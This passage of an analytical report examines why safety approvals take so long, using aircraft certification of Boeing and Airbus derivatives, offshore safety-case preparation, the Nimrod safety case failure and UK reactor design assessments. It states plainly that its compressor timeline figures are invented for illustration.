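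The Commission published an evaluation of ERA in November 2025. ERA (2025) said the evaluation confirmed that the agency was fit for purpose and needed more resources. It also said that a proposal to revise the law on the agency would follow by 2026. Railway Pro's *EU review calls for stronger, better-resourced ERA* adds that a shortage of resources had limited ERA's ability to carry out its growing duties. More staff at ERA might shorten the assessment but would not help the independent bodies, which CER says are so overloaded that they sometimes turn work away.

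An earlier French project gives some support to the case for simpler rules. SNCF began fitting digital radios in 2006 and concluded that the change was not significant for safety, and the French authority agreed. SNCF tested the radios on trains in normal service, fitted the rest of each series and then informed the authority by letter. EU-Rail says that nobody reported a safety event as a result of this approach. But the radios could still work on the old analogue network, and most carried only voice calls, so their record is weak evidence that companies could safely approve their own changes to equipment that controls a train's speed.

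## Certifying an aircraft type: three to nine years or more

According to the FAA, certifying a new type of aircraft in the United States can take five to nine years, and certifying a derivative of an approved type typically takes three to five. These periods are longer than most offshore and rail figures, largely because they start at the application, when the manufacturer is still designing the aircraft. Some recent programmes have taken even longer. Boeing's 737-7, the smallest version of an airliner already in service, received its certificate in August 2026 after almost a decade.

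A derivative receives an amended type certificate, which adds it to an existing approval. *Type Certification* (2007), the FAA's internal order on the process, allows only the holder of the original certificate to apply for one. A derivative can still contain much new engineering. The FAA approved the 737 MAX by amending the certificate of the previous generation of 737s, despite major changes from that generation.

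### From application to certificate

Two of the seven phases in the FAA's outline mainly concern the factory. The stages below lead to approval of the design.

| Stage | What the manufacturer does | What the FAA does |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Briefs the agency on the aircraft and applies | Assigns a project manager and works out how many staff it needs |
| Applicable rules | Proposes ways to deal with unusual features | Fixes the certification basis, including any special conditions |
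| Compliance plan | Lists the tests and analyses that will show compliance with each rule | Agrees the plan, the schedule and the milestones |
| Analysis and ground tests | Supplies engineering data and safety assessments, and tests the aircraft on the ground | Checks the data and inspects the prototypes |
| Authorisation for official flight tests | Corrects faults found in the inspections | Issues a type inspection authorisation |
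| Flight tests | Flies the tests and corrects any problems | Oversees the tests |
| Final findings and certificate | Finishes the documents, including the flight manual, and certifies that the design meets the rules | Verifies compliance and issues the certificate |

The FAA writes special conditions, which are rules for a single design, when its standard rules don't cover an unusual feature. It can also exempt a design from a rule. Settling these matters early helps because the manufacturer can't plan how to show compliance until it knows which rules apply.

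An FAA management team, the type certification board, meets the manufacturer before each major step. They agree to move to the next phase or try to resolve whatever is preventing it.

Manufacturers also fly prototypes for their own purposes, often long before the official tests. The type inspection authorisation allows tests that count towards the certificate, and the FAA grants it in phases on large projects, so an aircraft can fly for years before most of its official tests. The 737-10, the longest 737 MAX, moved to its second phase in January 2026, according to Aviation News' *Boeing 737 MAX 10 Advances to Next FAA Flight-Test Phase* (2026).

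A manufacturer that has finished its own tests and calculations can ask for a provisional type certificate. The certificate limits how long the aircraft may fly, and in what operations, while the FAA completes its findings.

### What the five-year limit means

Under US regulations, an application to certify a large aircraft is valid for five years, unless the manufacturer shows when applying that it needs longer. The FAA puts the time to certify a new type at five to nine years, so many applications limited to five years would expire before the aircraft was certified.

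The limit prevents a manufacturer from certifying a new design against very old rules, but it doesn't oblige the FAA to decide within five years. If an application expires, the manufacturer can apply again or ask for an extension. With an extension, the aircraft must meet the rules in force on a date the manufacturer chooses, no more than five years before the FAA issues the certificate.

A company that applies in January 2020 and receives its certificate in January 2028 must meet the rules as they stood in January 2023 or later. If the FAA adopted a new requirement in 2022, the company would have to meet it even though its prototypes might already be flying, and doing so could delay certification further.

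The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also allows five years for large aeroplanes. Its process follows much the same order. EASA agrees the rules and then a certification programme with the manufacturer, checks that the design complies, and issues the certificate.

An American aircraft also needs EASA's approval before European airlines can operate it. The FAA's order calls this kind of second approval "validation", a special form of certification that checks an imported design against the importing country's standards. The two reviews can overlap. EASA flew the 737-10 in September 2026, about a month before the FAA certified it (Vasile, 2026, *737 MAX 10 Certification Coming ‘Very Soon,’ Boeing CEO Says*).

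### Safety assessments can finish last

The FAA's outline puts system safety assessments, the documents most like safety cases, in the test phase. Work on them starts during design, but on the 737-10 they were among the last items finished.

In mid-July 2026, Boeing's *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026) put certification flight testing of the 737-10 at 98% complete, but the company was still submitting system safety assessments. It also had to finish the last of its development assurance reviews, which check that engineers followed a disciplined process for catching design errors. The fourth review was 60% complete.

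One likely reason for this order is that a safety assessment has to describe the final design. If a flight test leads engineers to change a system, they have to revise its assessment, and perhaps those of connected systems.

The 737-10 made its last test flight in late July, according to AirlineGeeks' *Boeing’s 737 MAX 10 Completes Final Test Flight*, and received its certificate about 12 weeks later. On 16 September, just under five weeks before certification, Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said that the company had three documents left to complete and that the FAA had considerably more to review than for the 737-7.

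These last 12 weeks are the part of the process most like an offshore regulator's assessment of a new safety case, which should take no more than 90 days under Australian law. In both, the regulator reads arguments about a largely settled design. But the FAA had already been reviewing documents on the 737-10 for years, and Boeing spent part of the 12 weeks finishing its own work. An authority that received all the documents at once would probably have needed much longer.

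### Five programmes

All the aircraft in this table are derivatives, so their times can be compared with the FAA's range of three to five years for derivatives but not with its range for new types. A launch is a commercial decision and may come some months before the application.

| Aircraft | Application or launch | First flight | Certificate | First flight to certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
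| Boeing 737 MAX 8 | Applied January 2012 | January 2016 | March 2017 | 13 months |
| Airbus A321XLR | Launched June 2019 | June 2022 | July 2024, from EASA | 25 months |
| Boeing 737-10 | Launched June 2017 | June 2021 | 20 October 2026 | 64 months |
| Boeing 737-7 | Review began around 2017 | 16 March 2018 | 3 August 2026 | 101 months |
| Boeing 777-9 | Launched 2013 | January 2020 | None by early December 2026 | 82 months so far |

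The date of the 737-7's first flight comes from The Philadelphia Inquirer's *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026), and the date of the 737-10's certificate comes from Boeing (2026). The start of the 737-7's review is an estimate based on the FAA's description of "almost a decade of extensive review".

The 737 MAX 8 and the A321XLR each took about five years, at the top of the FAA's range. The other three programmes in the table took nine years or more. All three were still uncertified when two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, and those crashes changed how the FAA works with Boeing. Five programmes are too few to give a reliable average, and two of the slow ones shared some problems.

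The FAA doesn't say which programmes its ranges are based on, and it last updated them in July 2025, before it had certified the 737-7 or the 737-10. Someone planning a derivative of a large airliner should probably allow five years rather than three. A serious design problem or a change in the law can double that.

### The DC-9's 205 days

Older airliners reached customers much faster. The shortest certification period in Lobner's *How Long Does it Take to Certify a Commercial Airliner?* is 205 days, for the Douglas DC-9, which was certified in November 1965.

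These two facts conflict, because 205 days after the DC-9's first flight on 25 February 1965 was 18 September, before the certificate was issued. Lobner's chart measures the time from first flight to first delivery, and in this case the delivery came before the certificate. The certificate came between eight and nine months after first flight, which is still sooner than for any aircraft in the table above.

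Lobner also reports that a group of aircraft mostly from the 1960s and 1970s averaged about 400 days from first flight to first delivery, while aircraft since 2000 have averaged about 800. The true increase is probably smaller than these averages suggest, because the older group consists of the 16 quickest aircraft in the chart, while the modern group includes slow programmes too and leaves out only one extremely slow Chinese jet. Some early aircraft took much longer than 400 days, including Concorde, at almost 2,500.

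The 777-9 has been flying for about as long as Concorde did before it was authorised, but has not yet been certified or delivered.

### Why the 737-7 took almost a decade

Flight testing and approval took more than eight years for the 737-7, compared with 13 months for the 737 MAX 8. The 737-7 is a shorter version of the same aircraft, and the FAA had certified the MAX 8 a year before the 737-7 first flew.

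One cause was a design defect in the engine anti-ice system, which heats the inlet at the front of the engine to prevent ice from forming there. Boeing discovered that in rare conditions the system could overheat unless the pilots intervened or the company changed the design. The FAA (2026) explains in its statement on the certificate that the heat could weaken the surrounding structure.

Boeing asked for a temporary exemption that would have let the FAA certify the 737-7 before the redesign was ready. It withdrew the request in January 2024, and the FAA certified the aircraft 30 months later. In July 2026, final approval of the new anti-ice system for production was still one of Boeing's last remaining tasks. The redesign may therefore have delayed certification by up to 30 months, though other work was also unfinished then.

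The law also changed after the crashes, when Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, made recommendations based on new evidence from the crashes about how pilots cope with confusing warnings. The FAA would not certify the aircraft until Boeing had addressed both the Act and the recommendations, including by changing the flight-control software and the system that alerts the crew.

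Boeing also developed a new angle-of-attack system for the 737 MAX family. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A false reading can set off misleading warnings, which the new system suppresses. Boeing tested the system on the 737-10 and made it part of the basic design of both aircraft.

The FAA also did more of the checking itself. It performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and crew responses to alerts, some of which it might once have delegated to Boeing's staff. It also required further tests, analyses and design changes.

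The causes overlapped, so it isn't possible to say how many months each one added. For example, a redesigned system needs a new safety assessment, and after 2020 that assessment had to satisfy stricter expectations. The 737 MAX 8's 13 months also isn't a good estimate of how long the 737-7 should have taken, because in that time the FAA approved the flight-control software that later contributed to both crashes.

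The 737-10 waited for some of the same changes, which helps explain why it received its certificate only 11 weeks after the 737-7. Vasile also attributes the 737-10's delays to supply problems. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the 737-10's approval triggered new safety requirements for the whole 737 MAX fleet. Boeing plans to fit the new anti-ice and angle-of-attack systems to aircraft already in service.

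### The 777-9: authorisations and engine seals

Boeing launched the 777X family, which includes the 777-9, in 2013, according to Air Data News. Boeing now plans to deliver the first aircraft in 2027, which would be seven years behind the original schedule, according to aero.de's *Boeing erwartet weitere Verzögerungen bei 777X* (2026).

In October 2025 Boeing (2025) recorded a $4.9 billion charge when it moved the first 777X delivery to 2027, a year later than previously planned. Ortberg told analysts that the delay came from the certification process and not from any new technical problem, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Boeing pushes 777X jet deliveries to 2027 amid certification delays* (2025). AVweb's *Boeing Pushes 777X to 2027, Takes $4.9 Billion Charge* reports that he attributed the delay to slower FAA authorisations for flight testing.

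This is one side's account. The FAA issues an authorisation after checking the manufacturer's data and inspecting the prototype, so we can't tell from the date alone whether a late authorisation was caused by a slow agency or incomplete data.

The authorisations affect the schedule. By mid-July 2026, six and a half years after the first flight, the 777-9 test aircraft had made about 1,700 flights, but only half of the planned certification testing was complete. Much of the earlier flying was presumably for Boeing's own purposes. According to Boeing (2026), the FAA had approved another phase, 4B, in the second quarter of the year. A fifth phase and the tests for long flights over oceans and remote areas still needed authorisation.

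A durability problem with some seals in the aircraft's GE9X engines then delayed the long-range tests. Ortberg said in September that Boeing couldn't get authorisation to start the tests until the certification plan for the seals was complete. GE Aerospace, which makes the engines, needed to do more testing than planned. It said it had found the cause of the problem and had delivered the first improved seals in August.

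The seals show why regulatory delays are hard to separate from technical ones. The FAA was waiting for a solution to an engine problem, but on a schedule the FAA would appear to be holding up the long-range tests.

Earlier in 2026, FAA head Bryan Bedford hoped to certify the Boeing 777X early in 2027, Air Data News reported. In late October, Boeing still expected the first delivery in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Boeing Narrows Third-Quarter Loss to $116 Million as Revenue Rises* (2026). By late November, however, Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* reported that certification was heading for another delay. ch-aviation's *Lufthansa keeps A340s longer as B777-9 delays extend to 2Q27* reports that Lufthansa, which is due to receive the first aircraft, is keeping older ones in service as a precaution.

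### Work the manufacturer would have done anyway

A manufacturer would design, build and test a new airliner even if no regulator required it to. First flight roughly separates this work from certification, because the manufacturer spends most of the time before it designing and building the aircraft.

The 737 MAX 8 took 62 months from application to certificate, 48 of them before the first flight. Even if all the time after the first flight counted as certification, it would be only about a fifth of the total. The A321XLR took 61 months from launch to certificate, 36 of them before the first flight, so the equivalent share is at most about two fifths.

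These shares are approximate. Boeing and Airbus would have flown their prototypes for some months anyway to find faults and measure performance, so the time certification added after first flight was probably shorter. Some certification work, such as agreeing the rules and writing the compliance plans, takes place before first flight. This adds effort, but most of it runs alongside design and may add little to the elapsed time.

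For the 737-7 the proportions are reversed, with about a year of the review before the first flight and more than eight years after it. Test flying took up little of that later period, according to the figures for July 2026.

| Aircraft | Test flights | Flight hours | Average hours per month since first flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737-7 | 441 | 686 | 7 |
| 737-10 | 976 | 2,060 | 34 |
| 777-9 | About 1,700 | 4,800 | 62 |

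An airliner in normal service often flies more than seven hours a day. Test flights need far more preparation and analysis, but a single 737-7 could have completed them all within a year by flying two hours a day. The ground tests took another 349 hours. Most of the eight years must therefore have gone into redesign, analysis, documents and review, or into waiting for them. The paperwork ran to tens of thousands of pages, according to Boeing's *FAA certifies 737-7* (2026), and the company had many formal meetings with the FAA.

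Boeing might have redesigned the anti-ice system even without a regulator, but it might not have held back the 737-7 until the new system was ready, because airlines were already flying other 737 MAX models with the old one. So certification probably added several years to the 737-7's schedule.

The 777-9's engines would have needed better seals whatever the FAA required, because airlines don't want engines with parts that wear out early, and GE Aerospace would still have had to test them. But Boeing might have started the long-range tests sooner if it hadn't needed the FAA's authorisation, so part of the delay may come from the order in which the FAA allows the work to proceed.

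## What takes the time in preparation

European railway companies report that upgrading a train's signalling equipment takes one to four years, and preparation probably accounts for most of that time. Preparation can take this long even when the work is modest, because many tasks can't start until others have finished. Extra staff shorten only some of these tasks.

### From a fixed design to a signed case

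A company that wants to add a compressor to a gas platform first has to settle what the safety case will cover, including which compressor it will buy, where the machine will stand and at what pressure it will run. It can't do this until it has made commercial decisions, such as choosing a supplier, and adding engineers won't speed those up.

*Guidance for UK Safety Case Compliance for Offshore Installations in Late Life* (McKay and Sentance, 2018) draws on the experience of six operators that had dismantled North Sea platforms or were preparing to. McKay and Sentance advise operators to freeze the engineering scope, because the risk assessments depend on it. If a contractor later changes the number or size of the ships it will use, the operator may have to rewrite the safety case. Operators typically start planning two to three years before production ends.

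But waiting for the final design before starting the case can also cause problems. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, guidance from Britain's regulator of military aircraft, warns that a late case may reveal faults in a design that is too expensive to change. The writers may then make excuses for the design. The manual advises teams to start as early as possible and add details as the design develops. In 1995, after receiving the first 13 cases for new offshore designs, HSE said that companies needed a better balance between including enough detail and submitting early enough in the project.

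Next, engineers and operators go through the drawings together, asking how each part could fail and what would happen if it did. The drawings must be detailed enough to show individual pipes and valves. Adding staff helps up to a point, since two teams can examine two systems at once. But someone still has to consider how the systems affect each other, and the few people who know the platform well can't attend every meeting.

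Analysts then work out how likely the main accidents are and how bad they would be. For the compressor, they calculate how much gas could escape, how long it would burn and whether the fire would block the escape routes. Extra analysts can study separate accidents in parallel, but they have to model a fire before they can calculate whether a wall would survive it. Specialists may also be scarce. For the first British offshore cases, companies often hired contractors for the numerical risk analysis even when they did everything else themselves, mainly because they lacked the expertise or the staff.

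A test needs a specimen, an available laboratory and often a result from the analysis, such as the heat that a wall must withstand. Adding staff does little to shorten testing, because a 1,000-hour endurance test still takes about six weeks. The company can save time by booking the laboratory early or testing several specimens at once.

Independent checkers can agree their criteria with the company during design, but they can't finish until they have seen the results. The company can't use its own staff instead, so it may have to wait for a qualified checker.

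British offshore companies must also consult the workforce's safety representatives when they prepare a case, although 19% of the representatives in HSE's 1995 survey seemed unaware of this. Consultation can't start until there is a draft that the crew can understand. It may take a full crew rotation because part of the crew is always ashore, and hiring more safety staff doesn't change that. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) quotes a railway inspector who told the Ladbroke Grove train crash inquiry that safety cases would not work unless companies wrote them in-house and involved everyone concerned. That is a reason to involve the crew from the hazard study onwards rather than show them a finished document.

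Extra staff probably help most with the writing, because different people can draft different chapters, and some chapters need no test results. But safety cases have grown, and some offshore ones now exceed 1,000 pages, according to *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)* (Burger, 2019), HSE's review of the 2015 Regulations. When HSE asked about unintended consequences of the new rules, 5 of the 14 operators that answered said that safety cases had become longer and harder to produce. Final approval comes after all the other work and depends on a few senior managers.

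### Why the longest chain sets the date

The table below gives invented but plausible figures for the compressor. A person-week is one person's work for a week.

| Task | Waits for | Weeks | Finishes in week | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the design and its use | Nothing | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| Find the hazards | Design | 3 | 11 | 18 |
| Analyse fires | Hazards | 8 | 19 | 16 |
| Test a fire wall | Fire analysis | 12 | 31 | 6 |
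| Independent check | Wall test | 4 | 35 | 8 |
| Consult the workforce | Fire analysis | 3 | 22 | 6 |
| Write the case | Fire analysis | 10 | 29 | 40 |
| Internal approval | Check, consultation and writing | 3 | 38 | 9 |

The case is ready after 38 weeks, the length of the longest chain of tasks, which runs from the design through the hazard study, fire analysis, wall test and independent check to approval. The total effort is 135 person-weeks, which five people could finish in 27 weeks if no task had to wait for another.

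Hiring more writers would not make the case ready sooner, although writing takes more effort than any other task. If they finished in 5 weeks instead of 10, the case would still be ready in week 38, because the writers already had 6 weeks to spare. The wall test takes only 6 person-weeks of effort, but if the laboratory can do it in 6 weeks instead of 12, the case will be ready in week 32. Cutting the test further would gain nothing unless the writers also worked faster, because the writing would then finish last.

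### A larger compressor in week 23

Suppose the supplier withdraws in week 23, and the company has to buy a larger compressor that holds more gas. A leak could then feed a longer fire, so the company needs a thicker wall than the one the laboratory has already spent four weeks on.

| Task | What the company has to do | Weeks | Finishes in week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Revise the layout and pipework around the compressor | 3 | 26 |
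| Hazards | Repeat the study for the changed parts | 1 | 27 |
| Fire analysis | Recalculate every fire that the compressor could feed | 5 | 32 |
| Wall test | Start again with the thicker wall | 12 | 44 |
| Independent check | Check the new results | 4 | 48 |
| Workforce | Consult again about the changes | 1 | 33 |
| Writing | Rewrite the affected chapters and finish the others | 8 | 40 |
| Approval | Approve the new case | 3 | 51 |

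The redesign takes three weeks but delays the safety case by 13 weeks. The company spends nine of the 13 revising the design, the hazard study and the fire analysis, and loses the other four because the laboratory was testing the wrong wall. The rest of the earlier work remains valid, including the study of hazards unrelated to the compressor.

The delay depends on when the change comes. In week 6, before the design was fixed, the same change would have delayed the work by about three weeks. In week 34, with the test complete and the independent check almost finished, it would add 24 weeks.

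A company can protect itself by allowing a margin. If it had tested the original wall against a longer fire than it expected, the test might have covered the larger compressor too. Writing would then have been the last task to finish, and the case would have been ready in week 43, five weeks late instead of 13. McKay and Sentance similarly suggest that an operator can study in advance what would happen if more or larger vessels came, which may save it from submitting the case again. The extra analysis takes effort at the start, and the company may never need it.

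### What the 2015 Regulations cost offshore operators

Between July 2015 and July 2018, British offshore companies had to bring the safety cases for 320 installations into line with the new Regulations. HSE's *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)* puts the one-off cost at about £140,000 for each production installation and £120,000 for each of the others. These figures cover updating existing cases, not preparing new ones.

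| Work | Best estimate per production installation |
|---|---|
| Independent verification | £45,000 |
| Adding information to the safety case and reviewing it | £30,000 |
| Explaining the changes to staff | £23,000 |
| Emergency response arrangements | £20,000 |
| Company policy on preventing major accidents | £11,000 |
| Safety and environmental management system | £11,000 |
| Total | £140,000 |

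Only about a fifth of the cost came from revising and reviewing the safety case itself. Expanding the verification scheme to cover equipment that protects the environment cost more. For non-production installations, work on the case cost about £10,000, and HSE used the same figures for the other costs.

The offshore cost estimates are rough because they come from a survey, workshops and interviews, and the companies that responded ran only about 135 of the 320 installations. HSE estimates £57,000 to £220,000 for a production installation. Companies' estimates for the management system ranged from £1,500 to £30,000, partly because large operators wrote one for their first few installations and copied it for the rest. Some operators also saved money by using a small in-house team instead of consultants.

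The whole exercise cost the industry about £43 million, against a forecast of £66 million. There were fewer installations than HSE had expected, and some of the work was easier. For example, senior managers agreed on the new accident policy more readily than HSE had predicted. But companies spent time working out what the rules required before the official guidance appeared, and then more time agreeing their submissions with inspectors.

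The regulator charged about £8,100 per installation to assess the updates, or £2.6 million in total. The companies spent about 16 times as much preparing them.

HSE doesn't say how many months each update took. At an assumed £700 a day, £140,000 pays for 200 days of work, which a company could have spread over almost any period. The three-year transition isn't a measure of how long an update took either, because HSE staggered the submissions so that it could assess them all in time.

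HSE also left the continuing costs, including the cost of five-yearly reviews, for a later evaluation because companies had only just finished the transition. The closest figure for reactors is NuScale's 2 million labour hours, though it is only loosely equivalent.

### The Nimrod safety case

The safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, a patrol aircraft in service since 1969, took almost four years to prepare and did not cover the danger that destroyed one of the aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. That aircraft caught fire after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel overflowed, ran back along the fuselage and reached a hot air duct.

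Haddon-Cave considered the Nimrod safety case the best opportunity to find this risk before the accident, according to *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the summary of his official review. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. The defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review in *Normalisation of Deviance*, published in the London Review of Books.

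BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open", meaning nobody had shown they were under control, and 30% "unclassified", meaning they had no rating for how serious they were. The two groups overlapped, and both included hazard H73, a fire caused by the hot duct. At handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the work, and it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified.

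Neither of the other organisations caught this. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports. The project team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 as tolerable.

Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful one would have prevented the accident. He found that those involved treated the case as paperwork because they assumed the Nimrod was safe after 30 years of flying. He also blamed years of budget cuts and reorganisation at the ministry, which distracted people from safety. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for its own failings and apologised.

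The work was rushed even though it took four years, because a long project doesn't necessarily involve much analysis. Even at £500 a day, £400,000 would pay for only about 800 days, slightly less than one person would work full time in four years. The total effort may have been larger, because the £400,000 may not include some of the ministry's own staff time.

A reviewer could have found several of the errors without repeating the analysis. The Military Aviation Authority lists these among others.

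| Claim in the safety case | The facts | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| A system would detect and put out a fire in the bay | The bay had no such system | The aircraft or its drawings |
| Crews used the duct only to start the engines | They routinely used it throughout the flight | The crews |
| Insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places | The aircraft |
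| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings were already leaking about 30 times a year in 1988 | Maintenance records |

Although hindsight makes the important errors easier to pick out, a reviewer could have counted the open hazards before the accident and seen that BAE Systems had only vaguely recommended further work on many of them. Asking the crews about the case would also have been revealing, because nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, had helped to prepare it and very few people there knew it existed. The full case was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

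A hot air duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, a further warning. The project team finished the case four months later, so it had enough time to look at H73 again.

Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable. He recommended that the armed forces prepare their own, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe.

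## What takes the time in assessment, and what has shortened it

British reactor assessments show most clearly what happens between submission and decision, because ONR publishes its more serious questions and the letters that close them. In those records, the longest delays came mostly from analysis the applicant hadn't finished. Regulators have saved time by settling early what an applicant will submit and by reusing earlier work. They have also left some checks to manufacturers' own engineers, a practice that came under scrutiny after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed.

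### Thousands of queries, few serious issues

During a GDA the regulators send three kinds of formal question. They use a regulatory query to ask for clarification or more information, which doesn't imply that anything is wrong. They raise a regulatory observation when they find a potential shortfall that needs new work, and a regulatory issue when the shortfall is serious and could prevent approval. The totals below come from ONR's *Summary of the GDA Assessment of Hitachi-GE Nuclear Energy, Ltd.'s UK ABWR* (2017) and *Summary of the Step 4 Assessment of the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2022).

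| | UK ABWR | UK HPR1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory queries | 1,519 | 1,774 |
| Regulatory observations | 82 | 60 |
| Regulatory issues | 2 | 0 |
| Technical meetings | More than 800 | More than 900 |
| ONR's spending on outside experts | More than £9.5 million | About £9.3 million |
| Length of the GDA | 47 months | 61 months |

The queries and observations include those from the environmental regulators. ONR alone sent 1,681 queries on the UK HPR1000. It sent 1,098 of them during the 23 months of the last step, an average of more than two every working day.

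The UK HPR1000 assessment took 14 months longer than the UK ABWR assessment, even though it raised fewer observations and no issues, so serious questions don't explain the difference. Hitachi-GE, which designed the UK ABWR, resolved two issues and still finished on schedule. An issue delays the final decision only if it takes longer to resolve than any of the other work, just as the longest chain of tasks determines when preparation finishes.

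Unresolved issues delayed the AP1000 assessment. Westinghouse still had 51 to resolve when it received interim approval in December 2011. It asked for a pause, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulator reports 'slippage' in assessment of AP1000 design*. ONR's *AP1000* dates the restart to August 2014, so the pause lasted 32 months. The remaining work took 31 months, compared with 12 for the UK EPR. Excluding the pause, the whole assessment took about seven years.

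That final phase involved about 600 documents, 500 more questions and 1,020 meetings, according to ONR's *Summary of the GDA issue close-out assessment of the Westinghouse Electric Company* (2017). ONR closed the first of the 51 issues on 14 October 2016 and the last on 21 March 2017. These dates don't show how long each problem took to solve, because ONR closed an issue only after approving its final report on it.

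### Two and a half years for one question

In April 2014 the regulators asked Hitachi-GE to define and justify the UK ABWR's source terms, the kinds and amounts of radioactive material that the plant would contain in normal operation. Much of the rest of a safety case, including the analysis of radiation protection and waste, depends on the source terms.

Hitachi-GE answered in January 2015, on the date it had promised. ONR's *Definition and Justification for the Radioactive Source Terms in UK ABWR* (2015) explains why the regulators found the answer inadequate. The calculations rested on assumptions that the company hadn't justified, its "average" figures didn't cover all the expected operations, and some significant parts were missing. The regulators held meetings and gave further advice until April, then raised a regulatory issue on 2 June.

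Hitachi-GE's *Resolution Plan for RI-ABWR-0001* set a target of 30 June 2016 for closing the issue. The company made more use of data from operating plants and revised its main documents several times. The inspector recommended closure in ONR's *Assessment of the responses to RI-ABWR-0001* (2016), dated 25 November, almost five months after the target.

The second issue concerned probabilistic safety analysis, which estimates how likely different chains of failures are. The table compares both issues with two observations that never became issues. The other three closing dates come from World Nuclear News' *UK ABWR clears last Regulatory Issue* (2017) and ONR's *Closure of Regulatory Observation RO-ABWR-0046* (2017) and *Closure of Regulatory Observation RO-ABWR-0038* (2015).

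| Subject | First raised | Became an issue | Resolved | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source terms | 28 April 2014 | 2 June 2015 | About 25 November 2016 | 31 |
| Probabilistic safety analysis | 20 August 2014 | 3 July 2015 | By 6 April 2017 | Up to 32 |
| Containment in severe accidents | 20 April 2015 or earlier | Never | 25 July 2017 | At least 27 |
| Additional electrical supply | 20 January 2015 | Never | 13 October 2015 | 9 |

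Four of the 82 observations are too few to give an average, and their closure letters can be misleading because an observation may be closed before the concern behind it is resolved. ONR's *Closure of Regulatory Observation RO-ABWR-0013* (2015) closed the observation on probabilistic analysis after about a year, but only because ONR had replaced it with an issue. The inspectors' report on the company's answers, ONR's *Assessment of the responses to RI-ABWR-0002* (2017), came almost 18 months after that letter.

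The original observation on source terms stayed open longer than the issue, because it also covered how the company would manage the data and reduce radioactivity. ONR's *Closure of Regulatory Observation RO-ABWR-0006* is dated 3 April 2017, 35 months after the regulators first raised the matter.

### Testing the usual explanations

Incomplete submissions are the best-supported explanation for long assessments. Both regulatory issues on the UK ABWR concerned analyses that any reactor needs, and NuScale's unfinished piping design and valve tests caused similar problems in the United States. On the UK HPR1000, ONR reviewed the quality of the whole case early in the last step, and the applicant used the findings to improve it. ONR raised no regulatory issues in that assessment, though one example isn't enough to show that the review prevented them.

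Rounds of questions lengthen an assessment mainly when an answer is inadequate. The regulators can send hundreds of queries at once, and different engineers can answer them. The source terms took 31 months because the first full answer was inadequate and the company had to rebuild the analysis. NOPSEMA limits the rounds of questions on a safety case, but the limit doesn't correct inadequate answers.

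Specialists are scarce, but it is hard to say how many months this adds. ONR hires outside experts when it has too few inspectors to meet the timetable, or when it lacks particular skills or software. For the UK HPR1000, it placed 26 contracts with outside experts, in 16 of its 21 technical disciplines. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which the British government set up in 2025, found a shortage of experienced people across the industry and blamed it partly on pay and an ageing workforce.

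There is less evidence about queues. Records of inspectors' working days don't show how long a document waited before anyone opened it. Regulators can also keep a queue out of their assessment times by delaying the start, as HSE did when it staggered the offshore updates.

New features add work, especially where regulators haven't settled what evidence they want. The BWRX-300 has "break exclusion zones", stretches of pipe where the designer argues that a break is so unlikely that the plant needn't be designed for one. Canada's regulator asked GE Vernova Hitachi for more evidence on these. ONR also needed outside advice on the unusual reactor building. But Step 2 took 12 months for this reactor and 16 for the Rolls-Royce SMR, which uses well-established technology, so novelty can't be the main reason for the difference.

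Design changes are common during assessment. EDF and Areva proposed 82 for the UK EPR, according to ONR, and 54 of them came in the final phase. The UK HPR1000's designers made 95. Each change can affect several technical topics, so ONR has to consider it as a whole. All 54 of the UK EPR's late changes were part of the companies' answers to outstanding issues, so freezing the design to save time would have left those issues unresolved.

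### Why inspectors read only a sample

ONR's inspectors spent just over 20,000 working days on the UK ABWR, roughly equivalent to 23 people working full time for 47 months. Hitachi-GE submitted more than 6,000 technical documents, so the inspectors spent an average of about three days per document, including the time for meetings and writing reports.

ONR considers it impractical and disproportionate to check every part of every submission. Inspectors choose what to examine based on how much it affects the risk, how new the approach is and how much they trust the quality of the submission.

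If a thorough check took ten days per document, checking all 6,000 would take 60,000 days of work, or about 12 years for the same team. Sampling avoids most of this work, but it probably saves less time on a poor safety case, because inspectors who lose confidence in one part have reason to examine others.

When a regulator checks only a sample of a safety case, it may never see an error outside that sample. The sample can show that the case is inadequate, but not that the rest of it is correct. Sampling therefore depends on applicants checking their own work properly, which the organisations behind the Nimrod safety case failed to do.

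ONR also saves time in a GDA by leaving some matters for the future operator. It records these as assessment findings, with 708 for the AP1000 and 243 for the UK HPR1000. Many need information about the site or the equipment supplier. ONR's *GDA assessment findings for Hinkley Point C* (2024) warns against comparing such totals, because some findings are routine tasks in building any nuclear power station.

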